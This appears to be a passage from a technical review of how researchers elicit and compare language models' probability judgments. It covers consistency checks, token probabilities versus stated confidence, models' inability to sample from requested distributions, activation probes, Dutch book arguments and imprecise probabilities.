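Tests that don't require knowing the correct answer are especially useful for forecasts, which may take years to check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for any task in which people cannot judge whether an individual answer is correct. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often broke such rules. The models sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, although a record can only stand or improve.

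*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts ten rules on a common scale by treating the forecaster's probabilities as market prices that a trader can change. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log(p′/p) if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, so the trader loses money by moving the price in the wrong direction. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

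Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement. The trader moves the prices to 45% and 55%:

- If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second.
- If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

The profit is about 0.01 either way. In general, for stated probabilities p and q, the best new price for the event makes the two profits equal, and the guaranteed profit is −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)), which is zero when p + q = 1. The same error gives a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 100%. For example, 89% and 1% also sum to 10 points less than 100%, but the profit is 0.057.

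Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. The reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the complement checks based on prediction-market questions and 52% of those based on news articles. On checks that only reworded a question, it failed 56% and 53%, respectively. Noise from rewording might therefore account for most of its failures on the complement checks.

More coherent forecasters were usually more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. The link was strongest for the product rule, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B), where profits had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The figures were 0.60 and −0.36 for complements, and 0.20 and −0.11 for the law of total probability. Only a limited set of forecasters took part. Stronger models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, but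 general ability probably does not fully explain the product rule result, because errors on a standard knowledge test had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error.

The product rule governs how a forecast should change with new information, so checking a model's answers against it comes close to testing whether the model updates its beliefs properly. But the check uses hypothetical questions, and a model might answer those well and still respond badly to actual news.

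Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's answers with the trader's adjusted prices. The new forecasts were more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more coherent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster that always says 50% passes the checks on complements, rewording and total probability, even though its answers give no information about what will happen.

### Incompatible answers that all seem likely

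Matta and colleagues applied similar rules to a model's confidence in its own answers. Besides the product rule, their structural metrics check that confidence in all the different answers to a question totals 1, and that confidence in a two-step question does not exceed confidence in its second step when the prompt supplies the answer to the first. For example, a model should not be more confident about where the director of *Jaws* was born than about where Steven Spielberg was born.

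The paper's main model was the version of Qwen that nearly always reported near-certainty. When it wrote its confidence, its probabilities for incompatible answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5.1 on average. This is roughly equivalent to giving six incompatible answers a probability near 1 each. Because its confidence was nearly always this high, it broke the two-step rule on only 4.9% of questions.

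When Matta and colleagues instead used the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed, the model violated the two-step rule on 31% of questions. That figure reflects how much the model's answers varied, not any probability it stated. Some of the violations may also be due to chance, since a share based on 16 samples can have a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points. If two questions were equally hard, sampling alone would often give the wrong one the higher share.

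In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) collected ten possible answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then asked the model separately whether each answer was correct. The model's probabilities for the ten answers often added up to more than 1, and the total was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly.

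They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic becomes more confident in a claim because the prompt mentions it. For example, it might give a 60% probability that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% that the same actor was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for this by dividing the confidence in an answer by the total confidence across all the answers considered. Combining the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree reduced calibration error by 0.077 on the trivia questions and 0.092 on a harder set, compared with the best existing method.

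A pull towards one half would also inflate these totals. If d is 0.1, the probabilities given to ten answers, exactly one of which is correct, would total 180%. Complements can distinguish the two explanations, because suggestibility should raise the probabilities of both "born in 1980" and "not born in 1980", while the pull keeps their total at 100%.

### One label, two formats

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested complements with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of the 160 items has three possible labels. For example, one sentence may support another, contradict it or do neither. For a given label X, the models judged whether the correct label was X, whether it was not X and whether it was one of the other two. They also divided probability among all three labels in a single multiple-choice question.

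Neither suggestibility nor a pull toward 50% explains all of Jev's errors. Its probabilities for "X" and "not X" totalled 105.4% on average, which fits suggestibility better than the pull. Other results look like the pull. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels totalled 114%, so each was about 4.7 points too high on average, while its probability for "one of the other two" was 4.3 points too low. But a uniform pull strong enough to explain the 114% would keep Jev's average answers between 14% and 86%. Jev often gave more extreme answers, and these were its most coherent.

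The size of a contradiction within one format also sets a minimum for how much that format disagrees with any format that is coherent by design. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always total 100%, but its yes-or-no probabilities total 114%, so the two formats must differ by at least 4.7 points per label on average.

The actual difference was 9.1 points, about twice the minimum. When Li and colleagues rescaled the yes-or-no answers to total 100%, the difference rose slightly, to 9.6 points. The formats distributed probability differently among the labels, which no check on the totals could have shown.

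A failed test may also reflect how the researcher reads the answer or words the question. When Li and colleagues read Qwen's answers from the probability of its first token, Qwen in effect answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities, it more often made the opposite error, answering "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. Jev's probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two" differed by 6.0 points on average, although both phrases describe the same event. That difference is about as large as Jev's average error on complements.

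The same rules can compare formats if the two sides of an equation come from different formats. For example, a tester could ask for the probability that a building is between 250 and 350 m tall as an interval evaluation, then compare it with the difference between the threshold probabilities for 350 m and 250 m. A mismatch might come from incoherent threshold probabilities rather than the change in format, so the tester should also check whether each threshold probability and its complement sum to 100%.

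## Stated probabilities compared with token probabilities, samples and internal states

Researchers estimate a model's probability judgments from its written answers, token probabilities, repeated samples, and probes, which are small predictors trained on the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues found opposite errors in Qwen's written percentages and its first-token probabilities, so the choice of method alone can change a result. The methods often disagree, but many of these disagreements are not contradictions because the methods measure different things.

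### Probabilities of the next token

A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. To get probabilities for a fixed set of answers, a researcher keeps only the logits f of those answers and calculates exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ) for each one. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies this formula to the logits of the numbers from 0 to 100 after the word "Confidence", which shows, for example, how much probability a model assigned to 70% when it wrote 80%.

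The formula leaves out any probability outside the chosen set. Suppose a researcher asks whether a building is taller than 350 m, and the model gives 8% to "Yes", 42% to "No" and 50% to other openings such as "The". The normalised probability of "Yes" is 16%, but it is calculated from only half of the original probability. If answers that start with "The" usually go on to say that the building is taller, 16% is far too low.

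Temperature also changes the result, because the software divides the logits by it before sampling. A 16% probability of "Yes" corresponds to a gap of 1.66 between the two logits. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap and lowers the probability to 3.5%, while a temperature of 2 halves the gap and raises it to 30%. If the model's curve is normal with a median of 300 m, these probabilities imply standard deviations of 28 m at a temperature of 0.5, 50 m at 1 and 97 m at 2. The median stays at 300 m because "Yes" and "No" have equal logits there, and dividing both by the same number keeps them equal.

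Token probabilities are also harder to use when the answer is a number. Llama-2 writes each digit as a separate token, so a first digit of 3 could begin 3, 30, 300 or 3,000. To find the probability the model assigns to a height above 350 m, a researcher has to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each number above 350, then add up the results.

A model that picks the most likely digit at each step can miss the most likely number. Suppose it spreads 45% of its probability over heights from 200 to 299 m, puts 40% on exactly 300 m, and puts the rest on 400 m or more. It will choose 2 as the first digit, so it can never answer 300. Words can have the same problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token.

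When an answer has several tokens, the researcher must also choose how to combine their probabilities. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is 90% using only the first token, 36% using the product of the two, and 60% using their geometric mean, a standard correction for length. Kim and Kang list studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether token or stated confidence is better, and show that which one does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

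Reasoning before the answer changes what the token probabilities mean. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to the conclusion that the building is taller than 350 m in 16% of runs, and the model always answers in line with its reasoning. The probability of "Yes" will be close to 0 or 100% in every run, and only the average over many runs will be 16%. For this reason, Gu and colleagues mainly count final answers instead of reading token probabilities.

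### Repeated samples

When the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, the share of "Yes" answers in samples taken at a temperature of 1 is only a noisy estimate of the token probability. With 100 samples and a true probability of 16%, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points. Samples are more useful for numbers, long answers and reasoning models, because they average over all the ways the model can reach an answer. The researcher still has to group answers that mean the same thing.

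Treating the share of samples that contain an answer as the model's credence in that answer assumes that the model gives each answer in proportion to its probability. In experiments where the prompt supplies the correct probabilities, models often don't answer in those proportions.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) asked five models how groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country answer survey questions. The models stated percentages for the options or wrote a list of 30 simulated answers, and for some models the researchers also read the token probabilities. The error in the table is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the real one.

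| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The unadjusted token probabilities had a larger error than the 0.363 that results from assuming every option is equally popular. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error, so its token probabilities evidently contained much of the right information but were too concentrated. The adjustment did little for Llama 3, so excess concentration accounted for only a small part of its error.

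The error was 9 to 44% higher for the lists than for the stated percentages. Some of this may be chance, because even 30 genuine draws from the real distribution would have an average error of 0.115. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding this noise to the stated percentages would give GPT-3.5 an error of about 0.31, close to that of its list, and Claude Opus an error of about 0.25, below that of its list. Chance could therefore explain the gap for GPT-3.5 but not for Claude Opus.

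In a survey task, a model may simply not know the right distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, removed this difficulty by putting the distribution in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o for one random choice per call and made 200 calls for each distribution. Whenever the prompt called for a spread of answers, GPT-4o gave a single option in more than 94% of calls:

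| Requested probabilities | Share of calls with the most common answer |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5, all equally likely | 94.3% |
| 50%, 30% and 20% | 98% |
| 70% and 30% | 100% |
| 1 or 5 equally likely, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% |

GPT-4o's answers depended on the requested probabilities but did not match them. When Jang and colleagues changed the requested mixture from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, the model went from answering A every time to answering B every time. A 70/30 split needs a gap of 0.85 between the two logits, but the actual gap was 14.75. Producing the split would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

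The same model described these kinds of distributions with average errors of 0.03, both when it stated percentages and when it listed 20 examples. Its average errors were between 0.43 and 0.52 across eight ways of asking for a single draw. One of the eight told the model to write a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose. For a 70/30 split, this means answering A if the number is below 0.7. The numbers it wrote for that task ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time.

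The lists of 20 were not really samples either, because GPT-4o wrote its examples in nearly the same order in ten separate calls, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. It seems to have built a list with the right proportions, which is another way of describing the distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of only one example, the large errors returned.

Much of the problem comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In three families of small open models, the average error was 0.19 to 0.20 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned versions. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the error rose from 0.236 to 0.442 over three rounds of tuning. Further training of a Qwen base model on code did not cause a similar increase.

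Rewarding correct answers would produce this pattern. If 70% of a group agrees with a statement, a model that always predicts "agree" is right 70% of the time, while one that predicts "agree" in a random 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Jang and colleagues likewise suspect that models rewarded for single answers learn to repeat the best one.

Some newer models vary their answers more. When asked for a random number from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 46% of calls, still more than double the correct share of 20%. For a random number from 1 to 100, its most common answer was 73, in 11% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls.

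Gu and colleagues found similar failures in Gemini and Qwen3 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the model had to choose one of four servers to guard, each with equal probability, so that an attacker who had watched it could not exploit a pattern. If the model chose evenly, an attacker who always hit the least guarded server would succeed 75% of the time. That attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

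Changing the temperature did not fix the problem, and very high temperatures also made the models fail to follow the answer format. The order of the options also mattered. Reordering a list of five game controls shifted the preference from "up" to "left" and "right". When Gu and colleagues supplied random numbers, however, strong models could convert them into the requested distribution, so these models lacked only a source of randomness.

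### Models that simulate better than they describe

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on nine tasks about human behaviour, using 17 models. They simulated a population by asking for one person's behaviour at a time and pooling the answers, and got a description by asking once for the whole distribution. The table shows how far, on average, probability would have to move along the scale to match the human data. The scale runs from 0 to 100 for moves in economic games and from 1 to 5 for survey answers.

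| Model | Game moves, simulated | Game moves, described | Survey answers, simulated | Survey answers, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reverses the usual pattern. Huang and colleagues ranked it second among the models for its simulations but last for its descriptions. The standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of the human value, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5. Training on individual people's choices may have taught Centaur to vary its answers as people do while weakening its ability to answer questions about a population.

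Huang and colleagues report that models trained on behavioural data generally do better at simulation than at description. Their results clearly support this only for Centaur, which did better at simulation on all nine tasks. The other three models trained on behavioural data did better at description on four, four and six tasks. Across all 17 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51, so models that did well at one method tended to do well at the other.

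The methods did not always use the same information. In one survey task, the simulation used each person's answers to 49 other questions, while the description concerned the population as a whole. On that task, Claude Opus 5 did slightly better at simulation than at description (0.34 against 0.39).

These comparisons measure accuracy, but two equally accurate readouts can disagree. Jang and colleagues also measured agreement by comparing Qwen3-8B's simulated survey answers with the distribution it described. The distance between them was 0.507 when every simulated person got the same prompt format, and 0.291 when the wording and the order of options varied. The spread of a model's samples therefore depends partly on how much the researcher varies the prompt.

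The distribution a model describes can also be specific to that model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, the five most likely destinations stabilized quickly over repeated calls to the same model, but Llama models of different sizes named the same five in fewer than 13% of cases.

### Judging coin flips and producing them

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested whether a model can recognise a distribution that it cannot sample from. They used ordinary software to generate sets of 100 flips from coins with 11 different biases, and asked Llama-3.1-70B whether each set came from a coin with a given bias. The model was good at rejecting wrong biases. It then generated its own sets of flips, one flip per call, and judged them the same way. Its flips failed to match the requested bias much more often than the software's, except when the coin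 always landed on the same side.

The accuracy of the flips depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of 1s differed from that probability by an average of 25 percentage points across 101 biases. Giving the probabilities of both outcomes reduced the average error to 12 points with the best wording. Chance alone would cause an average error of about 3 points. Longer reasoning improved Llama's results slightly but did not consistently improve those of two other models.

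Xiao and colleagues then used rejection sampling to turn the production task into a series of judgments. Suppose the target is 70% heads. Software flips a fair coin and shows the model each result, and the model accepts or rejects it. The model should accept every head and 43% of tails, so that 70% of the accepted flips are heads (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43) ≈ 0.70). Across four wordings, this method reduced Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6.

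The model still has to make a random choice for each tail, but errors in that choice affect the result less. If it accepts 53% of tails instead of 43%, the share of heads falls only from 70% to about 65%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the fair coin, which supplies randomness that the model lacks, and part may come from the new wording.

The result resembles the experiments by Hansson and colleagues, in which students evaluated intervals much better than they produced them, but the likely causes are different. Naive sampling attributes the students' gap to the small number of cases that people recall, whereas Llama had the exact probability in its prompt and nothing to recall. When judging, Llama was also given 100 flips at once and could compare their proportion with the target, but it had generated each flip in a separate call without access to the others.

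Giving an interval also requires no randomness. A model can follow the instructions while giving 218 to 382 m as its 90% interval every time, but it fails the coin task if it always answers "heads". The coin experiment is therefore not evidence that models evaluate intervals better than they produce them. That claim needs a separate test.

### Quantiles recovered from internal activity

A network represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers train a probe to predict something from these activations, such as whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. The result also depends on what the probe was trained to predict.

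*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* aimed to predict the distribution of a model's own answers. The researchers had Llama-2-7B continue each of about 66,000 artificial series of numbers, such as noisy waves, 100 times. They then trained probes to predict the mean, median and other features of those 100 answers from the activations at the end of the series, before the model had written any digits. One part of each probe predicted the answer's order of magnitude, and another predicted its value on that scale.

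The probes predicted the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. For series between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.006 when predicting either the mean or the median, a typical error of about 0.08. The mean squared error was 0.015 when predicting the answer the model gives if it always picks the most likely next token. That answer depends on a sequence of separate digit choices, which may be why it is harder to predict.

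Other probes predicted seven quantiles, from 2.5 to 97.5%. This is how often the resulting 90% intervals contained the model's answers:

| Series in the test | Series in the probe's training | Share of the model's answers inside |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Artificial | 90.5–91.3% |
| Real | Real, from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Real | Real, from other datasets | 82.1% |
| Real | Artificial | 67.7% |

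These figures are based on the model's own answers, not on true values. If a model consistently estimated the height of a 300 m tower at around 500 m, a perfect probe would give an interval near 500 m that contained 90% of the model's answers but not the true height. If nearly all of the model's answers were the same, as GPT-4o's were, the probe would learn to predict that answer with almost no spread.

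The researchers also compared the predictions with the real next number in each series. The probe's mean squared error was 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the average of the model's 100 answers, as we would expect if the probe imitated the model well. The study shows that much of the output distribution is already fixed before the model starts to write a number, but it doesn't show that the activations contain a separate belief about the world. The researchers didn't ask the model to state its quantiles, so we don't know whether they would match those from the probe.

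Other probes suggest that stated and token-based confidence come from partly different internal signals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variation in stated confidence than token-based confidence did. They also explained 45 points more of the variation in token-based confidence than stated confidence did. But they were poor at identifying correct answers, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

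*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Miao and Ungar (2026) found the signals for calibration and stated confidence in perpendicular directions within the activations, so one could change without affecting the other.

### Which mismatches are contradictions

One objection to all these comparisons is that the readouts measure different things. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards: a model's samples should match the distribution specified in a prompt, and its confidence in a claim should match how often such claims are true. A model can meet either standard while failing the other.

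The objection holds for the most striking results. When GPT-4o describes a 70/30 split correctly and then answers A every time, it fails to follow an instruction, but it does not hold conflicting beliefs about any fact. The survey simulations are even weaker evidence of such a conflict, because if a model estimates that 70% of people similar to a respondent agree with a statement, "agree" is its best prediction for that respondent in every call.

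The same applies to ordinary questions. If a model assigns a 16% probability to a building being taller than 350 m and a user asks whether it is, the model should answer "no" every time. Its sampled share of "yes" answers would then be 0%, and its token probability for "yes" could be close to 0%. Neither would contradict the 16%, because the user didn't ask for a "yes" in 16% of calls.

A mismatch is harder to excuse when the prompt asks for the probability that an answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, in both ordinary and reasoning models, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. A model asked about correctness may therefore report something closer to its readiness to commit. That would explain why its stated confidence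 differs from its token probabilities, but the stated number would still be a poor answer to the question.

Some comparisons survive the objection because they don't depend on how much a model varies its answers:

- **The preferred side.** A model that gives a 16% chance of "taller than 350 m" should prefer "no" when asked directly. If it prefers "yes", the two answers conflict at any temperature above zero.
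- **The median.** The threshold at which "yes" and "no" have equal token probabilities should match the median that the model states. Temperature changes the steepness of the curve around that threshold but not its position.
- **The written number itself.** The token probabilities of all the percentages that the model could have written show whether its "80%" was a firm choice or one of several near ties. Both readouts come from the same question and the same prompt.
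- **Predictions of its own answers.** If a model says that it will choose each of five numbers in 20% of calls and then chooses 3 in 94% of them, its prediction is false. This requires a question about the model's behaviour, since "20% each" could otherwise just repeat the instruction.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities contained the truth more often than the intervals the model wrote. This does not by itself show that the two are inconsistent, because a different temperature would have changed the width of the token-based intervals. A researcher could first choose the temperature that makes the token probabilities match the facts on one set of questions, then compare widths on another. Any remaining difference would be better evidence of inconsistency, provided that the same reasoning, if any, preceded both measurements.

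A model's ranking of answers by confidence is more robust across elicitation methods than the confidence levels themselves. For example, if token probabilities for three answers are 60, 70 and 80% and the stated probabilities are 80, 90 and 100%, both methods rank the answers identically but differ by 20 percentage points on each. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) separately measured agreement in ranking, agreement in level, and calibration for 30 models on 10 tasks. It found that the three measures diverge in important cases, especially in instruction-tuned models. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised the models' stated confidence without making it track their internal probabilities more closely.

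Changing the temperature cannot reverse the order of a model's token probabilities for two yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model states more confidence that building A is taller than 350 m than that building B is, but its token probabilities rank the two buildings in the opposite order. Temperature cannot explain this disagreement, but a researcher would still have to rule out noise from rewording and the possibility that one of the two measures reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

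## What disagreement between formats says about a model's beliefs

A model's answers in different formats can still conflict after a tester has allowed for noise, wording and temperature. There are at least four ways to interpret such a conflict:

- **One stored distribution.** The model has a single distribution for the quantity, and each format distorts its report of it. The random-slice theory in *LLMs are Overconfident* works this way, as does the Bayesian sampler that Zhu and Griffiths applied to language models.
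- **A constructed belief.** The model forms the belief while answering, so the belief belongs to the model together with the question and any reasoning before the answer. Reviews of research on people raise the same possibility, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.
- **An imprecise belief.** The belief is a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10 to 25%, and each format brings out a different member. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, though not to differences between formats.
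- **No justified attribution.** In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that present methods may not reveal a model's credences even if it has some.

If formats distort one stored distribution, the same correction should work across questions. If models construct their beliefs as they answer, their answers should follow the reasoning that precedes them, and formats that share the same reasoning should mostly agree. If beliefs are imprecise, formats should disagree most where the model gives the widest range. Keeling and Street's position predicts no particular pattern, because it is about what the answers can reveal.

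### A guaranteed loss

The traditional reason for calling conflicting probabilities irrational is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey set out in an essay written in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti developed in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the earlier pair of $1 tickets on the building's height. The argument assumes that people would buy or sell such a ticket at a price equal to their probability that it pays out.

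Suppose a model's probabilities for height bins imply a 16% chance that a building is taller than 350 m, but in a separate call the model gives a 90% chance that it is 350 m or less. A trader sells the model a ticket on each outcome at these prices, for a total of $1.06. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome is true.

| Actual height | "Above 350 m" pays | "350 m or less" pays | Model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
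| Above 350 m | $1 | $0 | −$0.06 |
| 350 m or less | $0 | $1 | −$0.06 |

If the two prices had totalled 94 cents, the trader would have bought both tickets from the model and gained 6 cents. Only a total of $1 protects the model from both trades. Conversely, no trader can guarantee a profit against prices that obey all the rules of probability.

A language model has no money to lose and could refuse the bets, but its answers would still conflict, because it has in effect priced the same ticket at 16 cents in one format and 10 cents in the other. The argument shows that these prices are incoherent, but the model could still have beliefs about the building.

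People are incoherent too, and we still say they have beliefs. In the election study that Imannezhad and colleagues reused, people rated two outcomes together as more likely than one of them alone in more than half of their judgments, yet they surely had opinions about who would win. Smolin and Wilder (2026) make this point in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, and propose asking how well a single belief predicts an agent's answers instead of demanding perfect coherence. Yamin and colleagues likewise accept that an agent can truthfully report beliefs that break the rules of probability.

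The reply has a limit because, as Wilder points out in the essay *do llms have beliefs*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour. Calling something a belief is therefore useful only if we hold it to some standard of rationality, even one that people regularly fail to meet. A model whose answers differ by 6 points between formats comes much closer to that standard than one whose answers in one format don't predict its answers in another.

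### Questions with different targets

Matta and colleagues point out that a violation of the probability rules refutes only the combination of two assumptions, that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the method reports them faithfully. Either could be false. They suggest concluding that the beliefs are incoherent if the method gives stable results when the wording changes. Stability is some evidence that the method is faithful, but an unfaithful method can also give stable results, as when a model reports 95% for everything.

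Two answers can also differ because they describe different things. In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three distributions that researchers often treat as one. Take a coin that lands on heads 70% of the time:

- The **completion distribution** describes how texts continue. It depends on what people choose to write, which can differ from what usually happens. Language models have associated bananas with green, for example, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.
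- The **response distribution** describes the answers a model should give when asked to predict the toss, which means "heads" every time.
- The **event distribution** describes the coin itself, with 70% for heads and 30% for tails.

Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to describe a model as overconfident when its token probabilities exceed its accuracy, as researchers often do. They argue that a model trained to give good answers should concentrate its token probabilities on its best guess. Two models can therefore assign the same token probability to a date of birth even if one states it flatly and the other adds "but not sure".

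Their alternative is second-order prediction, in which the model writes the probability as its answer. An accurate model would then report 70%, because that is the correct answer. The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls this "the only theoretically sound method", though the full paper makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but they regard this as a weakness in the model's knowledge or reasoning that further training can fix, whereas fixing token probabilities would require a different training objective or different data.

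This argument rules out many comparisons between token probabilities and written ones, but written formats can still be compared with each other. A stated interval and a stated threshold probability both describe the event distribution, so they should agree. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a written number reflects the model's real estimate. Models give 95% far too often for it always to be their best estimate, and training encourages a model to report its real estimate only if it rewards accurate probabilities.

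Even written answers can measure different things if the model misunderstands the question. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked three models for fair betting odds on their own answers. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the prompt was shorter. Mistral almost always gave odds higher than 1:1, while GPT-4 Turbo never did. The models had similar accuracy, between 67 and 71%, so they probably understood "odds" differently. A tester who converted these odds into probabilities would find that they strongly contradicted the models' stated confidence, even if each model had a definite belief.

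### Beliefs without a single number

Some people who are asked for a probability feel that no exact number is right. The theory of imprecise probabilities represents their belief with a lower and an upper probability. Someone with a range of 10 to 25% for "above 350 m" would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is true, and would sell the ticket for 25 cents or more, but wouldn't trade at prices in between.

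If a model's belief is a range of probabilities, two formats can give different answers without either misreporting the belief. For example, the model might say 12% when asked directly while its bins imply 18%, with both numbers inside the range. A trader could not exploit this gap by buying from the model at 12 cents and selling back at 18, because the model would refuse both trades. An answer of 40% in a third format would still be a contradiction, because it falls outside the range.

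Ranges can also distinguish two states that could produce the same single number. England and Wales jointly hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. A model asked which of them hosted it might give each 50% because it knows that both answers are defensible, or because it has no idea. Yang and colleagues call these indifference and ignorance, and expect narrow ranges in the first case and wide ones in the second.

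The first of two prompts asks for the most the model would pay for a $1 bet on each answer, and requires the prices to total exactly $1. The second asks for the smallest probability the model considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must not total more than 100%, and the amount by which they fall short of 100% measures the model's ignorance. If they are 50%, 20%, 5% and 5%, for instance, the ignorance score is 20%.

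In an artificial task, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini infer a rule for scrambling words from examples, and made some answers ambiguous by randomly putting letters in lower case. More ambiguity raised the uncertainty in the betting prices but left the ranges almost unchanged. When the model saw more examples, its ranges narrowed as its errors fell, but its ordinary stated confidence did not reflect the improvement.

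The ranges were less clearly useful on real questions, each of which had a single correct answer. The table shows how often each measure ranked a correct answer as more certain than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance.

| Questions | GPT-5, one confidence | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one confidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 85.9% | 86.2% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| MAQA | 75.8% | 77.1% | 68.9% | 73.0% |
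| AmbigQA | 77.6% | 77.1% | 66.9% | 71.3% |

Asking for a range helped Gemini by 4 to 5 points but made almost no difference for GPT-5. Yang and colleagues also compared several rules for predicting which answer a model would choose. The best rule predicted the answer with the highest lower probability, which is what a cautious agent with imprecise beliefs would choose. This suggests that the models may have such beliefs, but the rules used numbers from different prompts, and the prompt for ranges may simply have led the models to reason more.

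None of this tests coherence, because the procedure repeated the question whenever the numbers broke its constraints. Yang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the stated uncertainty is roughly rational and that the model understands the prompts. Imprecision could also explain any disagreement if the ranges were wide enough, since a range of 0 to 100% is compatible with every answer. Ranges can explain disagreement between formats only if they are fairly narrow, stay stable when the wording changes, and contain answers that the model gives in other calls.

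### Why measured confidence may not be credence

Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute a credence to a model. On a behaviourist view, a credence only summarises an agent's choices, so an agent has a credence of 70% if it chooses as an ideal agent with that credence would. On a mentalist view, a credence is a real mental state that helps cause those choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually mean the mentalist kind, because researchers cite reports and repeated answers as evidence instead of choices, and want models to be honest about their internal states.

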